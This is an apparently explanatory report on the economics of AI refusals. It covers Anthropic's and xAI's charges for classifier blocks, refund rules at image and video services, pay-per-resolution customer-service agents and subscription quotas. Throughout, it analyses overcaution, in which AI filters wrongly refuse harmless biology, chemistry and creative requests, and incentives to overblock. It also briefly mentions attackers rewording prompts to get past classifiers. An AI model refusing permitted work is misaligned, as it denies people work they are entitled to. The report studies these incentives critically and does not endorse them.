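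Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charges only in the categories where it measured few false positives. One such attempt is unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes industrial-scale campaigns that often run through networks of fraudulent accounts.

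### How the rule changed

Anthropic has previously charged for refusals that came before any output. In September 2025, it told developers they would pay for output tokens "up until the refusal", and *Streaming refusals* had the same sentence in May 2026. Neither version mentioned refusals without output. On 2 June 2026, *Claude Platform* (2026) announced that customers of Anthropic's own API were "no longer billed" for these refusals, which implies they had been paying until then.

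Anthropic introduced the waiver just before releasing Claude Fable 5, whose filters were unusually strict. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) called the model's safeguards "deliberately conservative" and warned that they would sometimes block harmless technical work. Anthropic didn't charge for refusals that came before any output and, in mid-June, didn't count them against rate limits either.

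On 24 September, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) that it was "resuming billing" in the three categories, ending a full waiver that had lasted 114 days. It had updated the biology classifier for its Fable models on 6 August, so it may have started charging again because mistakes had become rarer, although it doesn't connect the two events. Because charges changed in only some categories, researchers may be able to use the change as a natural experiment.

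### Mid-stream refusals and fallback

The exemption for cybersecurity requests ends once the model starts to reply. For a mid-stream refusal in any category, the customer pays for the input and the output already streamed. If Fable 5.2 reads a 2,000-token question and streams 500 tokens before the classifier stops it, the customer pays 3.6 cents, though Anthropic says to discard the partial reply. A block before the first word would have been free. With a 20,000-token document, a block just after the first word costs 16 cents more than one just before it, and the customer can't control which happens.

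If a customer isn't streaming the reply and a fallback model takes over partway through, Anthropic bills for the first model's partial answer but leaves it out of the response. The partial answer's tokens appear only in a record of each attempt.

When a fallback model answers after a billed refusal, the customer pays for both attempts. Suppose a biologist sends a 2,000-token question to Fable 5.2, a classifier refuses it before any output, and Opus 5 answers in 800 tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the Opus 5 answer costs 3 cents. The refusal adds 1.6 cents, bringing the bill to 4.6 cents. Fable 5.2 would have charged 4.8 cents for an answer of the same length, so the biologist pays almost as much for the weaker model's answer as for the stronger model's. If the refusal was a mistake, charging for it reduces Anthropic's lost revenue from 1.8 cents to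 0.2 cents, but doesn't prevent the loss of goodwill.

Switching models can also cost the customer the discount on cached input, which is usually 90%. According to Bricken and colleagues, storing the text costs 1.25 times the input price, or twice the input price for longer storage. A fallback model can't use the first model's stored text, so the customer would have to pay to store it again.

Anthropic's fallback credit covers this extra cost by charging the customer as if the fallback model had already stored the text. For 50,000 stored tokens at $5 per million, the customer pays 2.5 cents instead of 31. The credit doesn't refund the refusal itself. Anthropic applies it automatically when it handles the retry, but developers who write their own retry code have to claim it. On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* required them to claim it within five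 minutes and to resend the conversation unchanged. Refusals from the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 and refusals in bulk jobs carry no credit.

Routing later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour can save the customer more than the credit does. In a ten-turn conversation about a 20,000-token biology document, it could prevent nine refusals at 16 cents each, or $1.44. In June the routing covered only non-streamed replies, and Anthropic has since extended it to streamed ones. A company trying to maximize revenue from refusals would have had no reason to extend it. The routing doesn't help with refusals for reasoning extraction, which have no recommended fallback, so developers have to change the prompt.

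### xAI's flat fee

As of October 2026, xAI charges five cents for each request that it identifies as a violation before generation starts. The fee applies in the Responses API, one of its interfaces for developers. Customers pay the normal price for other requests that xAI flags.

Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so an ordinary request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs half a cent, a tenth of the fee. If xAI catches a violation only after the model has written those 500 tokens, the customer pays only the half cent. For short requests, an early block therefore costs the customer far more than a late one, even though xAI spends less on computing. On Azure and Bedrock, by contrast, late blocks cost the customer more. xAI's fee isn't based on computing costs, which supports the view that it is a penalty.

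xAI's fee is five cents regardless of prompt length, while Anthropic's charge grows with the input and, at Fable 5.2's price, passes five cents at 6,250 tokens. A single suspicious sentence therefore costs the customer much more under xAI's rule, while a long report costs more under Anthropic's.

At Grok's prices, the fee gives refusing a larger profit advantage over answering than in the earlier worked model. If computing costs a third of the price, as in that model, xAI keeps a third of a cent from answering the ordinary request and close to five cents from refusing it. Even for a request that is certainly harmless, answering would be more profitable only if a mistaken refusal cost xAI more than about 4.7 cents in goodwill. For a 500-token answer, refusing remains more profitable until the prompt reaches about 36,000 tokens.

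xAI's price list doesn't mention false positives, a start date or which rules trigger the fee. It doesn't list the fee for Chat Completions, another of xAI's interfaces, so someone testing the filters might avoid it by switching.

### The case for charging

Someone trying to get around a classifier can keep rewording a request until one version passes. If refusals are free, the failed attempts use up only time and perhaps some of the account's rate limit. The next table shows what the failures would cost if they were billed, assuming 1,000-token prompts, by the number of attempts needed for one success.

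| Attempts per success | Refusals free | Fable 5.2, refusals billed | xAI's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 | $0.79 | $4.95 |
| 10,000 | $0 | $80 | $500 |
| 1,000,000 | $0 | $8,000 | $50,000 |

If one attempt in 100 succeeds, even xAI's fee adds less than $5 to the cost of a success. Charges deter people only when the classifier is hard to beat or a success is worth little to them, and with a weak classifier the charges mostly just bring in a little money.

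Distillation is similar, except that the attacker wants many answers and already pays for each one. An answer from Fable 5.2 with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 4.8 cents. If the classifier refuses half the requests, billing the refusals raises the cost per answer to 5.6 cents. The cost rises to 12 cents at a 90% refusal rate and 84 cents at 99%. Charging for refusals therefore makes a good classifier more effective but can't replace one.

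A charge per refusal adds up to the same total whether an attacker spreads the attempts across one account or thousands, which gives it a clear advantage over penalties aimed at accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn suspected violators or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. In its consumer products, Anthropic may also temporarily apply stricter filters to users who repeatedly break the rules. But an attacker with thousands of fraudulent accounts can make so few attempts from each that none looks like a repeat offender.

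The charge is also easy to collect. According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, most organisations buy credits before they use the API, so Anthropic doesn't have to recover unpaid fees from abandoned accounts. The charge is a weaker deterrent if the attacker funds the accounts with someone else's money.

There is little evidence on how well charging for refusals deters misuse. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that, according to early evidence, new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. But it had resumed billing for refusals only 18 days earlier, and the estimate covers several methods together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the charge.

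### The case against charging

The main objection is that harmless users pay for the seller's mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial biology and harmless machine-learning work can trigger its classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A user may therefore pay for a refusal triggered by text that someone else wrote.

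Refusals for reasoning extraction are especially easy to trigger by accident. Developers often ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers, and Anthropic lists this among the common causes of these refusals. If the instruction is in a prompt that an app sends with every request, it could trigger repeated refusals. The developer may not notice, because the API returns a classifier refusal as a successful response, which error monitoring will miss. Anthropic's help page also says that customers pay only for "successful API calls", which a developer could easily take to mean that refusals are free.

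The person who pays the fee may not be the one who broke the rules. If a prankster sends 10,000 forbidden messages through a free app built on Grok, and xAI catches them all before generation, the app's developer owes $500. If the developer added a strict filter in front of Grok to avoid these fees, xAI's charge would increase overblocking in the app even if xAI's own filter stayed the same.

A fee can also discourage legitimate work. A researcher whose Grok requests trigger the fee one time in ten pays 9.5 cents for nine ordinary answers, about twice the usual price. Some researchers would avoid sensitive questions or use another company's model.

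The other part of the objection is that the seller profits from its errors. That profit differs greatly between the two companies. The table is based on a million harmless requests, each with 2,000 input and 800 output tokens on Fable 5.2, or 1,000 input and 500 output tokens on Grok 4.7. It assumes that every mistaken refusal comes before any output and in a category the company bills for, and that no fallback model answers.

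| Mistaken refusals | Anthropic: charges for them | Anthropic: revenue from answers | xAI: charges for them | xAI: revenue from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $16 | $47,952 | $50 | $4,995 |
| 1% | $160 | $47,520 | $500 | $4,950 |

When mistaken refusals rise from 0.1% to 1%, Anthropic collects $144 more in charges for refusals but loses $432 in revenue from answers. If computing costs are a third of the price, the savings on computing don't cover the loss, so Anthropic is better off answering. xAI collects $450 more in fees and loses only $45, so it would gain from the extra mistakes unless they drove customers away. Both companies could ignore these incentives when setting their filters, but only xAI's fee creates a clear financial reason to overblock short requests.

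Anthropic also has a commercial reason to refuse requests in one of its billed categories. The "frontier_llm" classifier enforces a restriction on building competing models, so Anthropic can charge customers for refusals that protect its own business. When Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to make these blocks visible, Willison welcomed the change but wrote that dropping the category entirely would be better.

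### Whether measuring false positives answers the objection

Anthropic's rule links the charge to accuracy. It exempts cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates. A company looking for revenue would have charged there first. By its own standard, Anthropic must reduce false positives in that category before billing for it. Anthropic says the list of billed categories may change as it continues to measure. xAI has not announced a link between its charge and accuracy.

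The weakness is that Anthropic decides what counts as a false positive, and its billing rules don't define the term. Its Fable safeguards block a "large fraction" of biology questions that could be used for good or harm, including questions about drug design, and the company advises against using the models for professional biology research. If a classifier designed to block drug-design questions stops a chemist working on a new medicine, Anthropic could count the refusal as correct even though the chemist would call it a mistake. A low false-positive figure could therefore reflect a broad policy as much as an accurate classifier.

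Anthropic also describes the measurement in two ways. Its developer documentation refers to "low volumes" of false positives, while its help page refers to the categories with the lowest false positive rates. A category can have few false positives because few people ask about the subject, and even the lowest rates could be high. Neither page gives a number or a cut-off. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false positive rate below 0.1% for the classifiers in Anthropic's distillation defences, but adds that Anthropic can still block and charge for legitimate requests.

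The share of charges that are mistaken depends partly on how common misuse is, so it can't be estimated from the false-positive rate alone, even when that rate is as low as 0.1%. The next table assumes that a classifier catches 90% of misuse and refuses one in 1,000 harmless requests.

| Misuse as a share of all requests | Correct refusals per million requests | Mistaken refusals per million requests | Share of refusals that are mistaken |
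|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

If misuse is rare, most people charged for refusals are harmless, even though the classifier makes few mistakes. Anthropic's billing pages don't give the share of refusals that are mistaken, which customers would need to judge whether the charge is fair.

A low overall false positive rate can also hide a group that receives most of the mistaken refusals. If toxicologists send 2,000 of a million harmless requests, and the classifier refuses half of those and none of the others, the overall rate is only 0.1%, but toxicologists would pay for refusals on half of their requests.

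Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow the safeguards, but its help page doesn't offer refunds. Refunds would make mistakes less profitable, but refunding only the charge would do little if few people asked. If one in ten wrongly charged customers complained, Anthropic would have to refund each of them ten times the charge, or 16 cents for a 1.6-cent charge, to cancel its gain from mistakes. Attackers could complain too, and checking each complaint would cost far more than the refund.

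A free allowance would be cheaper to run. Giving each account ten free refusals a day would protect most harmless users from charges, but an attacker with 10,000 fraudulent accounts would get 100,000 free attempts a day.

An outside audit would address the problem of self-measurement more directly. An auditor could randomly sample billed refusals in each category and publish the share that were mistaken. If the true share were 10%, an estimate from 1,000 refusals would usually be within two percentage points of it. The auditor would need access to customers' prompts and would have to decide whether refusing the chemist's drug-design question was a mistake.

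## Paying only for finished work: images, video and customer service

Anthropic and xAI charge for some refusals. Many image and video services charge only for work they deliver, and a few customer service vendors charge only when their AI agent solves a customer's problem. These sellers earn nothing from a refusal, so they have a reason to avoid blocking acceptable requests, but also a reason to deliver work they should have withheld. However, at least one video company charges full price for blocked work, and customers say that requests Google blocks still count against their daily quota, even though Google doesn't charge for them.

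### The cost of blocking a finished video

Some image and video services tell developers whether a block came before or after generation. Black Forest Labs, which sells image models, reports "Request Moderated" if it rejects a prompt or an uploaded picture before processing, and "Content Moderated" if it rejects the finished result. Runway, which sells its own and other companies' video models, lists separate codes for the two cases in *Task Failures*.

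Blocking output after it is generated is especially costly for video, and the seller bears that cost when customers pay only for completed work. A single Veo 3.1 request takes between 11 seconds and six minutes, according to Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*.

Runway's *API Changelog & Updates* lists a price of $1.50 for a five-second clip at 720p from a model called Seedance 2.5. Suppose a seller charges that price, computing costs a third of it, as in the earlier worked model, and a block before generation uses almost no computing. The seller would earn $1,000 from 1,000 harmless requests if its filter made no mistakes. The table shows what it would earn, not counting lost goodwill, if the filter wrongly blocked 50 of them. The last column gives the refusal threshold if a harmful clip costs the seller $10 and a mistaken refusal costs five cents in goodwill.

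| What the customer pays for | When the filter blocks | Profit with 50 mistaken blocks | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered clips only | Before generation | $950 | 10.4% |
| Delivered clips only | After generation | $925 | 15.4% |
| Blocked clips too, at full price | Before generation | $1,025 | Below zero |
| Blocked clips too, at full price | After generation | $1,000 | 0.50% |

A seller paid only for delivered clips loses $1.00 in profit on each clip mistakenly blocked before generation and $1.50 on each one mistakenly blocked afterward. If a better filter cut the mistakes after generation from 50 to ten, profit would rise by $60, so the seller could spend up to six cents per request on the improvement. A seller that charges for blocked clips has no such reason to improve its filter, apart from goodwill. It even gains from mistaken blocks before generation, because it collects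 the full price without paying to generate the clip.

The thresholds show the risk of completion-only pricing. The seller would withhold a finished clip only if the chance of harm were above 15.4%, compared with 0.68% for the short text exchange in the worked model. The assumed loss of $10 per harmful clip is probably too low, since a realistic fake of a politician could cost the company far more. At $1,000 per harmful clip, the thresholds fall to about 0.10% before generation and 0.15% after it. The seller tolerates about 50% more risk once it has made the clip, because blocking it then loses the whole price and saves none of the cost of making it.

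### Blocking early to save computing

A seller can avoid wasted work by blocking doubtful requests before generation, but at that point its filter can check only the prompt and any uploaded files. In the $1.50 example, an early block saves 50 cents of computing if the final check would have rejected the clip anyway. If the clip would have passed, the early block costs the seller $1.00 in profit and five cents in goodwill. Early blocking is therefore worthwhile for the seller when at least 68% of the blocked requests would have failed the final check, so up to about a third of the early blocks could be mistakes. If computing cost two thirds of the price instead of one third, early blocking would be worthwhile even when nearly two thirds of the blocks were mistakes.

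OpenAI's test of its picture generator suggests how much computing a prompt check can save. In standard mode, the check on finished images alone would have caught 598 of the 685 forbidden pictures. The prompt check caught only 60 that the image check missed, plus 469 that the image check would also have caught. For those 469, the prompt check mainly saves the computing needed to draw them.

The test also shows that a prompt doesn't reliably predict whether the image will break the rules. OpenAI wrote the prompts to produce forbidden images, yet 2,427 of the 3,112 images broke no rule. A filter that blocked all of those prompts would have stopped more than three acceptable images for each forbidden one. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the acceptable images its checks would have blocked, so the test gives no false positive rate.

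A seller can also avoid unpaid blocks by delivering something safer than the customer requested. OpenAI trains the generator's thinking mode to turn a request for a forbidden picture into a safe one, which helps explain why that mode produced fewer forbidden pictures in the test. A seller that charges only for finished work could bill for the safe version but not for a refusal.

The customer might then pay for a picture that leaves out what they wanted, and refund rules don't necessarily protect against this. According to Runway's *Can I have credits refunded*, its app automatically returns credits only after a generation error, not when a finished result fails to match the prompt.

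### What each service refunds

Most of the services compared here promise not to charge for safety blocks. In Manoila's *What is the Generation Failed error and do my credits get refunded?* (2025), the video company Luma says it deducts credits when a job starts and returns them automatically if the job fails, including when a moderation filter causes the failure. LTX's *Why was my generation blocked?* and Kaiber's *Why was my generation blocked due to content moderation* make the same promise. Kaiber resells models from several companies, so it may have to pay the model's maker for a generation it refunds.

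Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*, updated in April 2026, says that its services consume credits "upon generation" but doesn't mention blocked work. Hajar Toutsi, a community manager, explained the rule for Firefly, Adobe's image and video service, in a reply to ShanaLesai's post *Firefly keep resetting to 0 instead of showing the results* (2026). Toutsi wrote that Firefly deducts credits as soon as the customer clicks Generate and refunds them after any error, with "no exceptions".

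| Service | Charge for a safety block | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Veo 3.1, for developers | None | A customer reports that blocks count towards the daily quota |
| Luma | None | Automatic refund, which may take a few minutes |
| LTX | None | Automatic refund |
| Kaiber | None | Automatic refund |
| Adobe Firefly | None, according to a community manager | The refund follows an error message |
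| Runway app | Not stated for policy violations | Repeated attempts may lead to suspension |
| Runway API | Full price | Too many blocked requests lead to suspension |
| Midjourney | No published rule found | Subscription refunds only for accounts with under 20 minutes of computing time |

For its app, Runway's *Why am I receiving errors when trying to generate?* promises to return credits after a generation error but not after a policy violation. Runway may not deduct credits when it rejects a prompt immediately, so app users could still be getting these blocks free. Midjourney, an image service, sells subscriptions that include a limited amount of computing time. Midjourney's *Requesting a Refund* covers subscription refunds, and the 20-minute limit applies over the life of the account.

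### Runway's change of rule

Runway seems to have reversed its rule on refunding developers for blocked generations. In November 2025, Runway's *Content Moderation* said that the company refunded credits for any blocked generation, but that this was "subject to change". The newer *Content Moderation System* says that blocked generations cost as many credits as successful ones. Runway moderates both prompts and finished videos, but the document makes no exception for generations blocked at the prompt stage. Runway's changelog entries from May 2025 to October 2026 don't mention the change, so its date and reason are unclear.

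Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* lists a price of $5.50 for five seconds of Seedance 2.5 video at 4K. A block on that request would cost the developer 110 times xAI's five-cent fee.

Runway may have made the change because its business reselling other companies' models is growing. It began offering these models to developers in September 2025 and added many more in 2026. If those companies charge Runway for blocked work, Runway would lose money by refunding its customers. That would explain why it charges for late blocks on other companies' models, but not why it charges for early blocks on its own.

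Like xAI's fee, Runway's charge can lead developers to overblock in their own apps. Suppose an app sells each delivered clip for $2 and pays Runway $1.50 for every request, blocked or not. The app loses money on any kind of request that Runway blocks more than a quarter of the time, so it would do better to refuse those requests itself, even if nearly three quarters of them would have succeeded. If Runway refunded blocked requests, the app would lose nothing by trying them. The threat of suspension also pushes developers to refuse requests, and Runway advises them to add their own moderation if they need it to avoid being suspended.

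Runway lets developers loosen the filter that blocks recognizable public figures, but it tells them not to retry a request that failed for safety reasons. In the app, users can report a false positive to the research team, but support staff can't override the block.

Refund rules can't explain every difference in strictness. Kaiber says the video model Kling has the strictest moderation of any model it resells. Runway has also sold Kling models to developers since October 2026. A blocked five-second 4K clip from Kling 3.0 would cost $2.15 through Runway's API and nothing through Kaiber. If Kling's maker sets the filter for both, neither reseller's refund rule determines how strict it is.

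### Free blocks and Google's daily quota

Google tells developers that it won't charge them if Veo 3.1 blocks a video because of safety filters or other problems with the audio. The error message reads, "You have not been charged for this attempt." In an August 2026 forum post, *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, a developer quotes that message and complains that blocked attempts still count towards the daily quota.

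The developer was making an animated scene set in the 1940s, in which a man steps through a gate and reacts to the street. The first version included a crowd of tired families with suitcases. After Veo blocked it, the developer removed the references to hardship, and then removed everyone except the main character. Veo blocked all three versions with the same message. The account allowed only ten requests a day, so the three attempts used 30% of the day's quota.

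It was unclear from the message whether a safety filter or a technical fault had caused the failure, so the blocks may not all have been false positives. The developer planned to discard the soundtrack anyway but couldn't turn it off in the interface. The report is unverified, though Google has the same rule for other failed Gemini requests.

An older complaint, unmarco's *Harmless prompt blocked for safety, still counted against quota*, is similar. The customer asked Veo 2 for a camera shot moving past old shops in a European city, and Veo blocked slight variations of the prompt three times. Someone replying on the forum tried the prompt and got a video, which suggests that the filter was inconsistent or that the customer had used different settings.

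Counting blocks against the quota limits how much unpaid computing a customer can use and how many times someone can try to get past the filter, though Google hasn't given either as its reason. It also loses Google sales, because a customer who would have bought ten clips can buy only seven after three false positives, and can't buy the other three until the next day. For heavy users, the quota therefore gives Google a stronger financial reason to reduce mistakes. But harmless-looking requests still failed, so not charging for blocks isn't enough to prevent overblocking.

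Google's treatment of partly blocked work is less clear. Google tells cloud customers that if they receive fewer videos than they requested, some were blocked. In *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a thread on Google's cloud forum, a developer asks whether customers pay for a video that Veo has partly blocked, and whether the price depends on how much Veo generated. The developer says the documentation doesn't explicitly answer either question.

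Google's promise to developers may not cover customers who pay with credits. In *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable*, a customer complains that Google blocked harmless artistic scenes and did not refund the credits spent on them.

### Customers' reports about OpenAI and Adobe

Other forum posts describe OpenAI and Adobe charging for blocked work. These posts are unverified, and they can't show how common such charges are because people who get their credits back have little reason to post.

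In *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, a customer who had bought $50 of credits for OpenAI's video model Sora reports losing several to blocked prompts. The customer says the filter sometimes stops a video that is at least three quarters finished, and accepts that OpenAI has some justification for charging the full price because it has done the work. But the customer says OpenAI also charges the full price when it rejects a prompt almost immediately. The thread contains no official explanation, so the charge could have been a billing error.

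An earlier complaint about OpenAI's image service describes a different rule. According to *Image Generation*, OpenAI didn't charge if its first check rejected a request, but did charge once the request reached the image generator, even if a later check blocked the result. The customer reports paying 37 cents for a rejected edit and says photos showing ordinary bare skin often triggered blocks. One example is a request to remove a stranger from a holiday photo that showed the customer's girlfriend with bare shins. The customer had tested the billing only lightly, and someone who replied called the description of the moderation process speculation.

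If both accounts are accurate, the two rules give OpenAI different incentives. Under the image rule, customers pay the cost of late blocks, but OpenAI earns nothing from early ones. Under the Sora rule, an early block is more profitable than a finished video.

Some complaints about Adobe involve partner models, which other companies make and Adobe offers inside its own products. In Liam23681790ma9r's *When generating images through second-party models the credits get deducted* (2026), a customer says Google's Gemini models failed more than 80% of the time and Adobe deducted credits for the failures. Toutsi blamed unusually high demand and said Adobe automatically returns credits after an error. The post doesn't show that any of the failures were safety blocks.

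In a clearer example of a safety refusal, dani_ji complained of losing credits after Firefly refused to make a video. Toutsi found that the starting image showed a minor, which Firefly's rules forbid even in an innocent scene. Toutsi then repeated the request and recorded the credit balance before and during generation and after the error. Firefly returned the credits each time. This is a company's test of its own system, but it is more informative than a complaint without a record of the balance.

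Adobe's refund depends on the customer seeing an error. ShanaLesai reported that the screen reset when the picture should have appeared, with no error message. Toutsi replied that a missing refund usually means the generation succeeded, and suggested looking for the picture in the account's history. If a block appeared as a blank screen instead of an error, the customer might not know whether to expect a refund.

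Adobe may also have changed its practice. In *Firefly is consuming extra credits*, a December 2025 thread, a reply to a customer says there is no option to refund credits. That could refer to refunds on request rather than automatic ones.

Not getting a refund can be expensive. Firefly's own video model uses 100 credits per second at 1080p, so a five-second clip takes 500 credits, a quarter of the 2,000 that the Firefly Standard plan includes each month.

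### Charging for a resolved query

Customer service vendors charge for conversations in a similar way. Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin, which answers questions from a business's customers. Gupta reports that Intercom charges the business $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves, with a minimum of 50 resolutions a month. A shop for which Fin resolves only 20 conversations in a month therefore pays the minimum of $49.50, or about $2.48 per conversation.

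Other vendors use different units. Salesforce charges per conversation for its Agentforce agent. Zendesk charges per resolution and Sierra per outcome, though Gupta found no public rates for either. Gupta classed all four as outcome pricing, but the second coder put Agentforce in another category. The disagreement is understandable, because a conversation takes place whether or not the agent solves the problem.

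The billing unit greatly affects how much a refusal is worth to the vendor. Suppose a pharmacy wants its AI agent to pass questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist. Each conversation costs the vendor two cents in computing, whatever happens. If the agent answers and the vendor counts the query as resolved, the vendor earns 97 cents after that cost. If the agent passes the question on and the vendor can't charge for that, the vendor loses two cents.

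With the same $10 loss and five cents of goodwill as before, the vendor's refusal threshold is 10.3%, about 15 times the threshold for the short text exchange billed by the token. The vendor would profit from answering even if one question in ten led to harm. Charging for every conversation would lower the threshold to 0.50%, because the vendor would earn the same whether the agent answered or handed the conversation over.

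The monthly minimum has the same effect on small customers. If the pharmacy will have fewer than 50 resolutions however well the agent performs, it pays $49.50, and an extra resolution earns the vendor nothing. The threshold is again 0.50%. Once the pharmacy passes 50, each further resolution earns the vendor 99 cents, and the threshold rises to 10.3%. A vendor is unlikely to adjust its agent for each customer, but the example shows that a refusal doesn't always cost the vendor money under "pay per resolution" pricing.

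### Declining, handing over and answering badly

The vendor's earnings also depend on how the contract defines a resolution. It could require the customer to confirm that the answer worked, or it could count the conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't reply. The table shows what the vendor would earn at Fin's price under each definition, and what it would earn by charging for every conversation. Both definitions are illustrative and aren't any particular vendor's terms.

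| How the conversation ends | Customer must confirm | Silence counts | Fee per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer worked | $0.99 | $0.99 | Full fee |
| The agent hands over to a person | $0 | $0 | Full fee |
| The agent declines and the customer gives up | $0 | $0.99 | Full fee |
| The agent answers badly and the customer doesn't object | $0 | $0.99 | Full fee |
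| The agent answers badly and the customer asks for a person | $0 | $0 | Full fee |

If a business pays only for resolutions and a customer's silence counts as one, the vendor gets paid when the agent refuses and the customer gives up, but earns nothing when the agent hands the conversation to a person. Overblocking can then be profitable for the vendor. A contract could prevent this by excluding conversations in which the agent declined to help from billing.

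A bad answer is harder to exclude because nobody may notice it. A customer who receives wrong advice about two medicines has no reason to object during the conversation and may even thank the agent. Requiring customers to confirm that their problem was resolved therefore doesn't fully solve this, and it denies the vendor payment when satisfied customers leave without confirming. If only half of satisfied customers confirm, the vendor would have to charge twice as much per confirmed resolution to earn the same revenue.

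Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 1,000 monthly conversations should go to a pharmacist. If the agent answers all 100 itself and 70 of those customers don't object, the vendor earns an extra $69.30 under the rule that counts silence as a resolution. That amount is small compared with the possible harm, but the vendor may not bear much of that harm. The pharmacy might, but it also has a reason to tolerate too few handovers, because each one takes up a pharmacist's time.

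The business can check the agent's work in ways that a person buying a single video can't, because it has the transcripts and can see whether a customer comes back with the same problem. The pharmacy could review a random sample of conversations about medicines and refuse to pay for answers that should have gone to a pharmacist. It could also pay for justified handovers, but it would have to check that they were justified, as it would when paying for justified refusals.

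## Flat subscriptions and usage quotas

A company that sells subscriptions keeps the monthly fee whether it answers or refuses, while a company that sells finished videos earns nothing from a refusal. A short refusal saves the subscription company computing, but a subscriber who runs into too many refusals may cancel.

### Saving on answers and keeping subscribers

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 500 questions. If each answer costs one cent to compute, as in the earlier worked model, the seller keeps $15. Five extra refusals save it 4.5 cents. If those refusals raise the chance of cancellation by more than 0.3 percentage points, the seller loses more than it saves, even counting only one month's lost profit. For an ordinary subscriber, the risk of cancellation therefore easily outweighs the saving.

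But a seller can lose money on heavy users. A subscriber who asks 2,500 questions costs the seller $25 a month, so the seller would be $5 better off if that person left. Gupta notes that customers on a uniform price can differ greatly in how much computing they use, which puts pressure on sellers to control consumption. Usage quotas are one way to do that.

The quota also affects how much the provider saves by refusing a request. Suppose a subscriber has a weekly quota worth 100 answers, always uses all of it, and has five requests refused. A refusal costs a tenth of a cent to compute.

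| How the quota treats refusals | Answers the subscriber gets | Seller's computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| No requests refused | 100 | $1.000 |
| Each refusal counts as a full message | 95 | $0.955 |
| Refusals don't count | 100 | $1.005 |
| The quota measures computing | 99.5 | $1.000 |

Refusing a subscriber who uses the whole quota saves the seller money only if a refusal counts against the quota as much as an answer does. Under the other two rules, the subscriber spends the unused allowance on other requests. For subscribers who never reach their limit, a refusal saves the seller 0.9 cents under every rule.

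Some services sell extra usage to subscribers who run out, so a refusal that counts against the quota can lead them to buy more sooner. According to xAI's *FAQ*, Grok subscribers can buy extra credits from $5, at a higher cost per action than the usage included in their plan.

### How refusals count against each quota

The help pages for Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok explain the quotas in some detail, but leave gaps on how refusals count.

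In May 2026, Google switched its Gemini apps to limits based on computing use, which refresh every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. Subscribers complained of hitting the caps after a handful of prompts, according to Quartz (2026), and Google loosened the limits about a week later. *Google adjusts Gemini’s new usage limits in response to complaints* (Li, 2026) reports that Google also promised to deduct quota "only for successful completions".

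That promise may not cover refusals. Android Authority describes the failures it covers as system errors, which can affect about one request in ten, and a refusal that Gemini writes in ordinary text is not a system error. Under Google's *About AI usage limits*, which covers its Workspace subscriptions for organisations, a prompt counts towards the limit if it succeeds and generates a response, and so does a request to try again. A model-written refusal seems to meet that test, though a filter block might not. In the consumer app, Google also considers the length of the chat, so a refusal late in a long conversation could use more quota than one at the start.

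On ChatGPT's cheapest plans, a refused text chat doesn't use up any quota, because text chats are unlimited. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced this for free users in August, and OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* lists the same benefit for Go, a low-cost paid plan. Both plans still limit features such as image generation and file uploads. The cost of answering matters more to OpenAI when chats are unlimited, because no message quota limits how much a heavy user can cost the company, though it reserves the right to restrict abuse.

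Under OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, subscribers who use up their allowance for the coding agent Codex or the office tools, which are among OpenAI's more expensive features, can continue on credits. OpenAI doesn't count its automatic safety reviews in Codex and ChatGPT Work against the allowance, but it doesn't mention refusals. If a subscriber paying with credits asks GPT-6 Astra about a 20,000-token spreadsheet and the model declines in 50 tokens, the published rates imply a charge of about five credits. OpenAI gives five to 20 credits as typical for a spreadsheet task, so the refusal could cost as much as a small completed task. OpenAI reviews used credits only to correct billing errors or in cases of unauthorized account use.

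With Claude, the effect depends on the plan. On the Max and Ultra plans, use of the Fable models counts towards the subscriber's usage limits and can take up to half of the weekly limit. On the cheaper Pro plan, Fable runs on usage credits. Anthropic's billing rules for refusals also apply in the Claude apps, so a Pro subscriber presumably loses credits when Fable refuses a biology question. Anthropic doesn't explain in its help pages whether the same refusal counts towards a Max subscriber's weekly limit.

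In June 2026, xAI began introducing a shared weekly usage pool for Grok. xAI measures usage by computing, so a high-quality video uses far more of the pool than a chat message. xAI's FAQ doesn't cover blocked pictures and videos. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, warns on one page that failed generations count against Grok's limits. On another page, citing user reports, it says that prompts blocked before processing generally don't count, while generations that fail after processing has begun typically do. That pattern would fit a quota based on computing, but Atlas Cloud's account is second-hand.

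### Moving flagged chats to another model

A subscription seller can also save money by sending a flagged request to a cheaper model. When the Claude apps switch a flagged conversation from Fable to an Opus model, it stays there unless the user switches back. Opus 5 costs 37.5% less than Fable 5.2 at API prices, so if those prices reflect computing costs, Anthropic saves money on every later message in that conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation.

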